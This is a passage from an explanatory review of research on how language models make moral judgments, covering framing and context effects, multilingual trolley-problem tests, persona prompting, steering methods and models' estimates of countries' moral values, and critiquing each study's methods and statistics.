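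Some of those 24.3% may not be mistakes, since a reader may reasonably trust a narrator's account of their own quarrel less than a neutral report of it. Similar doubts apply to *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), whose test includes rewordings meant to preserve the facts while stressing different values. One of them changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", which many people would say describes a different post.

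Human answers could help settle such cases. If people judge both versions alike, a model that changes its answer is probably reacting to the wording. If most people change their answer too, the rewording has probably changed the meaning, or people are subject to the same framing effect. Either way, the model's change is not evidence of a weakness peculiar to models. As in any test of framing, some people would also need to answer the unchanged question twice as a baseline.

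### Which added facts move people and models

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good. In one, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers used GPT-4o to write up to three variations of each dilemma and checked them by hand. One variation spells out further benefits of breaking the rule, such as preventing more crimes by the gang, another describes the hostages' screams, and the third makes the hostages your own family.

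Each model answered every version 60 times, with three forms of the question and both orders of the options. The table shows how much each change raised the probability of breaking the rule, which is the cost-benefit choice. The model figures are averages over the 108 dilemmas that had all three variations, while the human survey used 20.

| Change to the dilemma | People | Average of 22 models |
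|---|---|---|
| States further benefits | 8 points | About 10 points |
| Describes the suffering vividly | 11 points | About 6 points |
| Puts family or friends at risk | 12 points | About 5 points |

So these models do respond to changed facts. Models that usually follow rules shifted about as much as those more willing to break them. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors.

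Sauter and Schirmer conclude that different considerations influence people and models most. The ranking for models is fairly clear, but the ranking for people is not. The survey's 95% confidence intervals run from 4 to 13 points for benefits and from 5 to 19 points for family, so the true order could easily be the reverse. Participants were also told to go with their gut feeling, which may have favored screams and family over a calculation of benefits. The 132 respondents were unpaid volunteers, 86% of them with a European background and 71% under 35.

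The survey is even weaker evidence about particular dilemmas. Each person saw one of the four versions of each dilemma, so about 33 people answered each version. By the usual formula, the shift for a single dilemma has a margin of error of more than 20 points, about twice the average shift. Sauter and Schirmer correlate these shifts with those of each model and find mostly weak relationships. They infer that a model can agree with people on the basic dilemmas without responding to context as people do. That may well be true, but with human figures this noisy, even a model that responded exactly like people could show a weak correlation. The survey does support the conclusion that all three changes, on average, make people like these respondents more willing to break a rule.

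Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't test morally irrelevant additions, so some of the models' shifts might have occurred with any extra text. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short, unrelated story, about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell for example, before dilemmas from the same original collection. In the ambiguous dilemmas, these stories changed the probability of a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

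That figure counts movement in both directions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5 to 10 points in the table, where opposite shifts cancel out, but it is still large enough to be a concern. In dilemmas with a clearly right answer, Llama 3.2 3B chose it about 30 points less often with an unpleasant story than with none. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the rate of right answers by at most 9 points in any model. Most of the effect on Llama therefore came from having a story at all, which could not have been known without testing neutral stories. Three of the four models were small, and Shaw and colleagues tested no people.

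In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), positive emotions generally made models rate an act as more acceptable, and negative emotions made them rate it as less acceptable. People may not share this pattern, since human annotators varied much more. Remorse, though a negative emotion, made the act more acceptable to both models and people.

### The same verdict with different motives

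A model can also respond to a changed fact in the same direction as people while interpreting the story differently. Wu and Dreher asked five models about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They compared the models' ratings on a six-point scale with published answers from two human samples of 125 and 742 people. The table shows how the ratings in the smaller sample changed when the physician spoke up.

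| Rating of the physician | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | -0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | -0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both thought better of a physician who spoke up. But people saw somewhat more hostility in the physician and no greater wish to help, whereas every model saw a greater wish to help. A researcher who used these models to learn why people distrust whistleblowers would miss much of the distrust. That would be an example of "interpreting alignment as explanation," which *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists as an error.

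High correlations again hid part of the problem. Llama 3.1 8B's character ratings for the four situations correlated at 0.92 with the human averages, but it rated the silent physician (4.09) and the one who went to the newspaper (4.08) almost the same, so it did not reproduce one of the main contrasts in the experiment.

### Remedies for unstable answers

Hwang and colleagues tried to make models less sensitive to framing. In their method, VALIGN, they instruct the model to rely on its core values and then change the numbers the network computes as it processes the prompt. They add a pattern extracted when the model is asked what values guide its decisions, and remove patterns that vary with how vivid or immediate the options sound. The table shows how often three small models changed their choice between two options after a reframing.

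| Model | No remedy | Told to evaluate objectively | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

Asking the models to be objective backfired badly, since a model that guessed would change its answer about half the time. VALIGN helped all three models, Llama the most. Before VALIGN, plain paraphrases changed about 20% of Llama's choices. With VALIGN, reframing changed 13%, which suggests that the method made Llama less responsive to wording in general.

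That could be an improvement, or the model could have become less responsive to the facts as well. The main results can't show which, because they measure only stability, and a model that always chose the same action would score a perfect 0%.

The worry is realistic, because Sauter and Schirmer used a similar technique on the same Llama model to control how it responded to added facts. By subtracting the relevant pattern, they could cancel or even reverse the effect of further benefits, vivid suffering or a family connection. The model's scores on tests of general ability fell by only about 1 to 3 percentage points, so those tests would do little to reveal that it had stopped taking such facts into account.

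## Answers across languages and countries

Most of the tests described so far were in English and compared models' answers with a worldwide average or a small sample of people. But Moral Machine visitors' answers differed somewhat between countries, and people around the world use chatbots in their own languages. Several research groups have therefore tested whether a model's answers change with the language of the question, or with the person or country the prompt tells it to represent, and whether these changes match the differences among people.

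### MultiTP: one set of dilemmas in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) adapted the Moral Machine into a test called MultiTP. They wrote 460 short dilemmas in English about six of the nine features (species, number, age, status, fitness and gender) and used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages. Each dilemma appears twice in each language, with the order of the two groups swapped, which makes 98,440 prompts in all.

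The prompt describes a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, lists the two groups (a boy and an elderly man, for example) and breaks off after "it should save". The model completes the sentence by naming a group, which makes refusals rarer. This format also avoids label bias, because the groups have no labels such as "Case 1" or "A". When the groups swapped places, 18 of the 19 models kept their choice in at least 94% of dilemmas. Mistral 7B did so in 97%, although Oh and Demberg found that it usually changed its choice when labeled outcomes swapped places.

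Crowd workers checked the translations by rating samples in 44 of the languages on a five-point scale. The average rating was at least 3 in 39 of these languages, and lowest in Amharic, Polish, Albanian and Latin. About eleven languages, including Polish, had only one rater, and 63 had no raters.

Jin and colleagues describe a model's preferences in each language with six shares, such as the share of dilemmas in which it spares the younger group. The misalignment score is the Euclidean distance between these shares and the human ones. It runs from 0 to about 2.45, and a gap of 24 percentage points on all six shares would produce a score of 0.6.

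The human data are grouped by country and the model's answers by language, so the two have to be matched. For a country with several languages, such as Belgium, the paper describes averaging the scores for Dutch, French and German, weighted by number of speakers. According to an appendix, however, the main analysis doesn't use the country list. The headline scores are instead averages over languages, weighted by number of speakers worldwide. It is therefore unclear how far these scores compare a model's answers in a language with the choices of people who speak it.

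| Models | Misalignment (0 is a perfect match) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.55 (70B), 0.75 (8B) |
| Llama 3 | 0.56 (70B), 0.57 (8B) |
| Llama 2 | 0.83 (7B), 0.91 (70B), 1.10 (13B) |
| GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o Mini | 0.64, 0.81, 1.45 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.77 (7B), 1.20 (72B) |
| Mistral | 0.80 (7B) |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, Phi-3 Medium, Phi-3.5 MoE | 0.94, 1.07, 1.08 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.96 (2B), 1.08 (9B), 1.17 (27B) |

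Larger models' moral preferences were not reliably closer to people's. In the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 families, larger models were further from people than smaller ones were. This is the opposite of Takemoto's scaling law and another reason to doubt that the law holds beyond his set of dilemmas.

As with the distances in Takemoto's studies, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model disagrees with people. If we convert the worldwide AMCEs into shares, answers chosen by coin flip are about 0.50 from the human figures, closer than any of the 19 models. A model that always sides with the majority is about 0.80 away. Jin and colleagues attribute GPT-4o Mini's score to its all-or-nothing answers, such as sparing humans over pets every time. But unless the paper put the human figures on a different scale, such answers can't fully explain a score of 1.45, and the model must also oppose the majority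 on several features.

### Languages with fewer speakers

Other research had found that models tend to match people better in languages with plenty of training text. Jin and colleagues looked for the same pattern using each language's number of speakers, and didn't find it. The correlation between number of speakers and misalignment was between -0.07 and 0.09 for every model, and never statistically significant. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment score, for example, was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, compared with 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.57 in Maltese.

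The result shows that misalignment is no greater in smaller languages, but the models could still understand the dilemmas less well in those languages. A model that understood no Maltese and picked groups at random would score about 0.50, better than Llama 3.1 70B did in English. A smaller problem is that the number of speakers is only a rough guide to the amount of training text. Hindi has far more speakers than Icelandic but much less text per speaker.

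### Whether a language can stand for a country

Japanese and Icelandic are each spoken mostly in one country, but many languages are spoken in several. MultiTP lists Spanish as a main language of 20 countries and territories, including Spain, Mexico and Equatorial Guinea, and a model asked in Spanish gives one set of answers for all of them. For both Britain and Rwanda, it lists only English, although most Rwandans grow up speaking Kinyarwanda. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their translations also ignore dialects, so the list can support only approximate conclusions about countries.

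The models' answers don't follow cultural lines. Jin and colleagues sorted the languages into four groups by Llama 3.1 70B's preferences. One group, in which the model gave more weight to animals, included Dutch, Georgian, Tamil and Yoruba. Another included English, Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, and a third included Hungarian, Thai and Zulu. These groups don't resemble the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters in the human data. Differences in translation quality, or in how well the model knows each language, seem a more likely cause than culture.

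A model can read a dilemma in one language and reason about it in another, so "the model's answer in Chinese" is ambiguous. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two languages separately in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. Nine models judged 847 everyday conflicts from Reddit and 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese collection. Each model read every story in English and in Chinese, and reasoned about each version once in each language.

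In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when the story and its reasoning were both in English, and sided with them when both were in Chinese. When the two languages differed, its verdict followed the language of the reasoning. Across the nine models, changing the reasoning language shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for changing the story's language.

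The prompts controlled the reasoning language with instructions such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". These instructions assign a persona as well as a language, which may account for some of the 7.2 points. Still, a study that only translates its prompts does not control the reasoning language. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, failed to reason in Chinese even when told to.

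### Agreement with people who answered in the same language

A fairer test of whether models adapt to their users compares the models' answers in each language with those of people who judged dilemmas in that language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 13 open models using UniMoral, a dataset of dilemmas and human judgments, both collected separately in six languages. It used 194 dilemmas per language and counted the majority's choice as correct.

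The table gives the models' average weighted F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. If the correct answers are evenly split between two options, random guessing scores about 0.50, and giving the same answer every time scores about 0.33.

| Language | Agreement with people who answered in it (F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
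| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models matched English speakers much better than anyone else, though these figures would be about equal if models took on the values of whichever community they were addressing. Translation can't explain the gap, because nobody translated these dilemmas. But the low scores aren't good evidence that the models' values differ from those of other speakers. In Hindi, the models did about as well as a program that always gives the same answer, which suggests they had trouble with the task itself. The English dilemmas may also have been easier, since researchers collected each set independently.

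Farid and colleagues also translated three other datasets and counted how often a model's verdict on a scenario changed with the language. For scenarios first written in English, the models' English verdicts differed from their Spanish ones 18% of the time, from their Russian ones 20% and from their Chinese ones 21%. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation, like the 4% to 13% that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found when they repeated the same prompt.

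One example shows how hard such changes are to interpret. Somebody has stopped exercising with a trainer and explains that the trainer is taking a break after overworking herself. A model accepted this explanation in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, rejected it in Arabic, and gave no usable verdict in Hindi. Its stated reason in Arabic was that the trainer could no longer train effectively and that continuing with her was pointless. This looks more like a misreading of the story than a reflection of Arab views on exercise.

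On scenarios of Chinese origin, the models agreed with Chinese judgments slightly more when they answered in Russian than in Chinese. The best score was only 0.51, so the ranking of languages on these scenarios means little. Farid and colleagues also found that, in the UniMoral data, the moral values of the people who judged the dilemmas were poor predictors of the models' choices in the same language. For instance, how much those people cared about preventing harm had no significant effect in any of the six languages.

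People, like models, can give different verdicts in different languages, but this foreign-language effect is too small to produce a drop from 0.75 to 0.32.

### Personas exaggerate political differences

Researchers can also assign the model a persona instead of changing the language. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave 10,000 crash dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B under each of 14 personas. The personas formed seven opposed pairs, such as "a conservative person" and "a progressive person". The human figures came from Moral Machine visitors with the same traits.

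For each pair, Kim and colleagues calculated the distance between the two sets of nine AMCEs. Among people, age and gender made the most difference and politics made very little. In GPT-4o, the conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, much further apart than any other pair. The two smaller models also shifted most with politics, and were less stable than GPT-4o under the other personas.

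Much of GPT-4o's political gap came from social status. The conservative persona spared people of higher status more often, while the progressive persona favored people of lower status. No human group showed this reversal. If status accounted for the whole gap of 0.48, the share of choices sparing the higher-status person would have differed by 24 percentage points between the two personas. Random variation over 10,000 dilemmas would produce a gap of roughly 0.1 at most, so it can't explain the political result, though it may explain some of the smaller gaps.

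An exaggerated persona can still bring a model closer to the group it represents. The table shows each persona's distance from the matching group of people, and the first row compares the model with no persona to all visitors.

| Persona | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| Conservative | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| Progressive | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| Older | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Younger | 0.95 | 0.89 |
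| From a Western country | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| From an Eastern country | 0.72 | 0.69 |

GPT-3.5's answers were closer to people's with 13 of the 14 personas, but GPT-4o's were closer with only six. With the progressive persona, GPT-4o's answers were further from those of real progressives than coin flips would be, at about 1.07.

The Llama 2 figures are nearly useless for some personas. The model gave a valid answer to 93% of dilemmas without a persona, but to only 7% as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person. Kim and colleagues generated their dilemmas by Takemoto's method, so the labels were probably unbalanced, and label bias may account for some of the shifts. Label bias is less likely to explain GPT-4o's shift, which was concentrated in status.

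The wording of the personas may also matter. "You are a progressive person" prompts the model to act out what makes progressives distinctive, but a real progressive considering a car crash may not be thinking about politics. Kim and colleagues used only one template, so their study can't show whether a longer or more ordinary description would reduce the effect.

### Steering a model with a panel of personas

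A group of personas might do better than a single persona that overshoots. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a method called DISCA on this idea in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*. DISCA uses only the scores that the model gives to "A" and "B" before turning them into probabilities, and adjusts the gap between them. It doesn't retrain the model or use the human answers it is meant to match.

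The method starts with four personas for a country, based on the World Values Survey. Three represent young, middle-aged and older people, and the fourth represents the country as a whole. The model scores every dilemma under each persona and also without one, with the options in both orders to cancel position bias.

In an invented dilemma, a model must choose between saving a child and saving an old man. Without a persona, its score for saving the child is 1.5 higher than its score for saving the man, so at a temperature of 1 it chooses the child 82% of the time. Under the four personas, the gaps are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They average 0.5, which corresponds to choosing the child 62% of the time. DISCA moves the gap most or all of the way from 1.5 to this average.

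Next, DISCA looks for a small improvement on the average by trying random shifts around 0.5. It rates each by how much closer it comes to the four personas than the original 1.5 was. Moving away from one persona lowers the rating more than moving equally far toward another raises it, so the search avoids shifts that one persona would strongly oppose. DISCA then averages the shifts, giving the highest-rated ones the most weight.

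DISCA runs this search twice and compares the results. If both searches give a correction of +0.10, DISCA adds all of it. If one gives +0.30 and the other -0.10, it adds less than 2% of the average of the two. The searches tend to give conflicting results when the personas disagree, so in those cases DISCA stays close to the plain average.

Finally, after about 50 dilemmas for a country, DISCA starts to mix in a running average of its earlier scores for that country. The weight of this average grows to 93% of the score by the last of the 310 dilemmas.

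Dao-Sy and colleagues tested seven models on MultiTP dilemmas for 20 countries, in each country's own language. The distances use the same six shares as before.

| Model | Distance before | Distance with DISCA | Reduction | Countries improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.849 | 0.668 | 21% | 20 of 20 |
| Magistral Small (24B) | 0.403 | 0.350 | 13% | 16 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.454 | 0.346 | 24% | 18 |
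| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.575 | 0.466 | 19% | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.453 | 0.362 | 20% | 17 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini (3.8B) | 0.638 | 0.571 | 10% | 17 |
| Gemma 4 E2B (2B) | 0.495 | 0.478 | 3% | 14 |

Simpler prompts reduced the distance less than DISCA did. With Phi-4, a paragraph describing the country's values left the distance almost unchanged, at 0.452. Asking the model to answer as six different personas lowered it to 0.364, which is most of the reduction DISCA achieved.

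Dao-Sy and colleagues tested which steps of the method mattered. The personas and the running average produced nearly all of its effect. The most elaborate step, the search for a small improvement, made the average result very slightly worse in all seven models.

A more serious problem is that the country seems to matter little. When the researchers gave two Qwen2.5 models the personas of a random or very different country, the distance rose by only 0.001 to 0.003 in the 7B model and about 0.02 in the 14B model. DISCA's total gains in the same runs were about 0.09 and 0.07, respectively. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than knowledge of the particular country.

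A likely explanation for the gain is that the answers become less extreme. The running average pools all six features, so late in the test a dilemma about pets and one about executives get nearly the same score. That would be a strange way to make moral decisions, but it does well on the distance measure. A program that spared the more popular side 68% of the time on every feature would be only about 0.2 from the worldwide human shares, closer than any model in the table. However, choosing 68% requires human data, which DISCA never gets. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favors less extreme answers, and that choosing the right temperature is enough to get some of the gain.

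The order of the six preferences is a better test of whether a model has learned a country's priorities. With DISCA, the correlation between the model's six shares and the human ones was on average -0.01 in Llama 3.3 70B, -0.35 in Phi-3.5 Mini and 0.56 in Phi-4. In Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-3.5 Mini, the method reduced the size of the errors without getting the priorities right.

The method also needs access to the model's scores, which many commercial providers don't offer, and survey data, which exist for only about 66 countries and territories. It did work on some other tasks. On a test of social norms in 17 countries, it raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 55.4% to 57.6%, though averaging the personas worked equally well.

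### Why Japan's score of 0.00 is not zero

Researchers who compare countries often use rescaled Moral Machine scores, which are easy to misread. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) uses scores from the Moral Machine's website. For sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00.

Japan's figure seems to mean that Japanese visitors didn't care how many people died. In fact, their AMCE was 0.374, so they spared the larger group in about 69% of choices, compared with 76% worldwide. The website calculates each score as

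(country's AMCE - lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE - lowest AMCE)

The country with the weakest preference therefore always gets 0 and the one with the strongest always gets 1, however close together they are. Of the 130 countries in the full dataset, Japan had the weakest preference for saving more lives, but its preference was still clear. In all 130, people on average favored the larger group, the young and people of higher status.

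A score of 0.50 is the midpoint between the weakest and strongest preferences, and doesn't mean indifference. Ng and Kasneci describe it as the median country, but it isn't necessarily, because most countries could lie on one side of it.

The scores also depend on which countries are included. The website ranks 117 countries without naming the 13 it leaves out. Ng and Kasneci could reproduce its age scores only by excluding Guernsey and Réunion, the two places with the strongest preference for the young. Including these small territories changes the age scores of the four countries in the study by as much as 0.12, even though the answers from those four countries stay the same.

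Ng and Kasneci used the scores mainly to rank countries, because rescaling doesn't change their order. They asked four models whom a robot should help first in nine situations, such as a hotel evacuation or a tutoring session. The models made 57,600 decisions in total, answering in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. Ng and Kasneci then checked, for example, whether a model favored the larger group more often for countries where people had a stronger preference for it.

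The models mostly didn't put the countries in the right order. Their average score was 0.09, on a scale from -1 (every pair of countries reversed) to 1 (every pair in the right order). Mistral Large scored highest, at 0.32. In nearly half of the results on group size, a model's answers were identical for all four countries, usually because it always helped the larger group.

Such a model sides with the majority of Japanese choices, just as it sides with the majority of American ones, so Japan's 0.00 doesn't mean that the model violates Japanese preferences. Ng and Kasneci make the same point, and object only that the model doesn't vary the strength of its preference.

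Two features of the design weaken the result. The larger, younger or higher-status side was always option A, so some of the apparent preference may be position or label bias. Ng and Kasneci checked this by subtracting the same amount from every result, but that would barely change the order of the countries in any case, and it can't detect a bias that differs between languages. The audit also assumes that countries would rank in the same order on whom to help first as on whom to save from death, but nobody has tested this assumption with people.

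### Should a model match local preferences at all?

Dao-Sy and colleagues argue for matching. Every model has default preferences, and the research they cite finds that these are closest to the views of people in rich Western countries. Leaving the default alone therefore applies one population's preferences to everyone else. The countries furthest from the default also tend to have the least data and computing power with which to change it. Ng and Kasneci add that robots that repeatedly help the wrong people first, by local standards, could make access to care and services unequal.

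The argument against matching models to local preferences is that a popular preference can still be a bad basis for a decision. Jin and colleagues write that a closer match to a culture "may or may not be desirable", since some preferences are harmful or parochial. Ng and Kasneci note that the Moral Machine data may reflect existing power structures, and that local norms can conflict with anti-discrimination law. Dao-Sy and colleagues also accept that a small distance between a model's answers and a population's doesn't show that the majority should decide.

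Social status is a good test of the two positions. Visitors from all 130 countries tended to save executives over homeless people, so a model that matched any country's choices would do the same. But on the website's sliders, visitors most often asked for equal treatment. A model that matched their choices about whom to save would therefore follow a policy that many of them had rejected.

A national average can also misrepresent an individual user's values. Dao-Sy and colleagues say a system should never infer a person's values from their nationality and should follow the user's stated preferences where it can. Ng and Kasneci leave it to regulators and the organizations that deploy robots to decide when to adapt to local norms, when to apply universal rules and when to require a human decision.

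Whether a model should reproduce a population's percentages depends on what the model is for. A model that stands in for Japanese survey respondents should choose the larger group 69% of the time, as they do. A self-driving car that did the same would save the larger group in about two thirds of crashes and the smaller group in the rest, more or less at random, which is hard to defend. A car that followed the majority would save the larger group every time, in both Japan and the United States. Differences between countries in the strength of a preference would then affect the car's decisions only when two preferences conflict, as when it must choose between one child and two old people. MultiTP's matched dilemmas exclude such conflicts by design.

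## Estimating the moral values of whole countries

A model can match a country's preferences, or stand in for its people in a survey, only if it has accurate information about what they think. Crash dilemmas test this indirectly, through the choices the model makes. A more direct test is to ask the model how the average Nigerian or Canadian, for example, would rate a statement about right and wrong, and then compare its estimate with survey data.

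### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Many of these tests use questionnaires instead of dilemmas. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people build their moral systems on a few basic kinds of intuition. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) describes the questionnaire's second version, which has 36 statements on six scales. People rate each statement from 1 to 5. One loyalty statement is that children should learn to be loyal to their country. The table follows Dolan's (2026) summary in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*.

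| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Care | Compassion |
| Equality | Support for equal treatment and equal shares |
| Proportionality | Reward according to merit |
| Loyalty | Solidarity with one's own group |
| Authority | Deference to traditions and leaders |
| Purity | Sanctity and the avoidance of degradation |

Unlike a forced choice, this questionnaire doesn't make people trade one consideration against another. Somebody can give every statement a 5 and get the top score on all six scales. People in a country with high "moral concern" therefore agree strongly with the statements, but they don't necessarily behave better. Their scores may also partly reflect how freely they use the top of a rating scale.

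### Estimates for 48 countries

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI models' estimates of countries' moral values with the answers of 90,802 people in 48 countries (93,198 people in an earlier version of the paper). According to Dolan, the researchers weighted the human answers so that each country's sample matched its population by age and sex.

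They then asked several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would rate each statement. They asked every question ten times and collected 103,680 answers, which corresponds to six model versions rating 36 statements for 48 countries.

Zewail and colleagues measured the overall error for a country as the Euclidean distance between its estimated and actual scores on the six scales. The distance is the same whether the estimates are too high or too low, so finding the direction of the errors requires comparing the scores themselves.

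The models overestimated the moral concern of people in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in some non-Western ones, such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. On individual scales, the models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries and to underestimate equality and purity almost everywhere.

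As a check, Zewail and colleagues gave similar tests to Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. To see whether using English was the problem, they also surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concern of non-Western populations. In the crash dilemmas, too, prompting in local languages had not reliably brought models' answers closer to people's.

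Another check used a different theory, morality-as-cooperation, which sorts moral values by seven ways in which people cooperate, including family ties, reciprocity and bravery. The same pattern appeared in data from 63 countries in 29 languages. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the 36 statements of one questionnaire, though a general difference in how countries use rating scales could affect both results.

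### How a correct average can hide too little variation

Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, compares the models' errors to human stereotyping, in which people see their own group as more virtuous than others. But a model can overestimate some countries and underestimate others without favoring any of them, if its estimates are too similar across countries. The table shows an invented example with three countries' average purity scores.

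| Source | Country A | Country B | Country C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Model 1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Model 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Both models get the worldwide average exactly right. Model 1 also puts the countries in the right order, but its gap between A and C is 0.8 points instead of 2.0, only 40% of the real spread. Researchers call this error compression. Model 2 has the right spread but the wrong order. A full test therefore needs at least the average, the spread between countries and the correlation with the survey.

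Model 1 overestimates country A and underestimates country C. If A were a typical Western country and C a typical African one, these errors would match the pattern Zewail and colleagues found. That assumption is plausible for purity, because many non-Western countries probably score higher on it. Compression alone can't explain why the models underestimated purity in most countries, because that also requires a general downward shift in their estimates.

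Countries with unusual scores could help distinguish between the two explanations. If a Western country has very high scores, models that favor the West should still overestimate them, while models that compress differences between countries should underestimate them.

### Moral scores in the World Values Survey and Pew data

Two 2025 studies measured compression more directly, using the World Values Survey and a 2013 Pew Research Center survey. The World Values Survey asked people in 55 countries how justifiable they considered 19 things, such as divorce, bribery and political violence. Pew asked people in 39 countries whether eight things, such as drinking alcohol, are morally acceptable. Both studies converted the answers to a scale from -1 (never acceptable) to 1 (always acceptable).

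*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) derives the models' scores from sentence probabilities instead of asking for a rating. The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences, such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never", and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. The score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If the model assigns "always" three times the probability of "never", the score is about 1.1, and the reverse gives about -1.1. The researchers averaged the scores over five pairs of words, including "right" and "wrong", and two sentence patterns.

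| Measure | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, people | -0.58 | -0.24 |
| Average score, five models | 0.10 to 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| Variance, people | 0.075 | 0.138 |
| Variance, five models | 0.004 to 0.021 | 0.006 to 0.032 |

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so these figures imply that the spread in the models' scores was about a fifth to a half of the spread in the surveys. The models also rated nearly everything as more acceptable than people did. This may be partly because "right" is a more common word than "wrong", which would raise every country's score on every topic.

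The gaps in variance between the World Values Survey and the models were largest for sex before marriage and homosexuality, the topics on which countries differ most. For homosexuality, the variance was 0.209 in the survey and at most 0.018 in any model. In the scores from Qwen and BLOOM, homosexuality was even among the topics with the most agreement.

These figures are weak evidence about modern chatbots. The five models had between 125 million and 774 million parameters, and two were versions of GPT-2, from 2019. Differences between log probabilities and survey ratings are also in different units, so the ratio of the two spreads depends on how the researchers rescale the scores. The models' failure to identify which topics divide countries is more informative than that ratio. None of the correlations between the models' variances and the surveys' variances was statistically significant,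 though with 19 topics in one survey and eight in the other, only a strong correlation would have been.

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, tested about 20 models. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.50 with the World Values Survey and 0.62 with Pew. For Llama 3.3 70B, both correlations were close to zero, and for Llama 2 70B they were -0.33 and -0.60.

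The difference in method may explain much of this gap. GPT-4o gave its ratings as numbers, while the Llama scores came from sentence probabilities. Meister and colleagues found that models describe human opinion more accurately when they write out the figures than when researchers read them from token probabilities. Llama's near-zero result may therefore be a poor measure of what it could have estimated if asked.

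GPT-4o's correlations have a different problem. They cover every combination of country and topic, and much of the variation is between topics. For example, people almost everywhere condemn stealing more than divorce. A model that reproduced such differences between topics and ignored the country's name could still get a fairly high correlation. Similarly, a rule that only separated good deeds from bad ones got 0.99 on Dillion and colleagues' scenarios.

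Averaged over all the models, the largest errors were on political violence (0.95), suicide (0.92) and stealing (0.84). The smallest were on the death penalty (0.36) and euthanasia (0.38). Sex before marriage isn't among the ten worst topics because this ranking measures how far the models' scores are from people's, not whether they vary enough between countries. Most countries put stealing near -1, so a model that gives everything middling scores makes a large error on it. Its error on euthanasia is smaller, even if its scores don't reflect which countries accept euthanasia.

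The human averages in both studies are also flawed, because the researchers counted "don't know", refusals and unasked questions as 0 on a scale that runs from 1 to 10. Each refusal therefore counts as stronger condemnation than the lowest real rating. If 90 people give an average rating of 4 and ten refuse to answer, the average falls to 3.6. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) notes that missing answers are most common on sensitive questions in authoritarian and religious societies. The zeros could therefore exaggerate the differences between countries on topics such as homosexuality, and make the models appear to compress those differences more than they do.

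### What newer models estimate

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 48-country test with 2026 models. Two studies from September 2026 tested newer models on similar questions and got different results.

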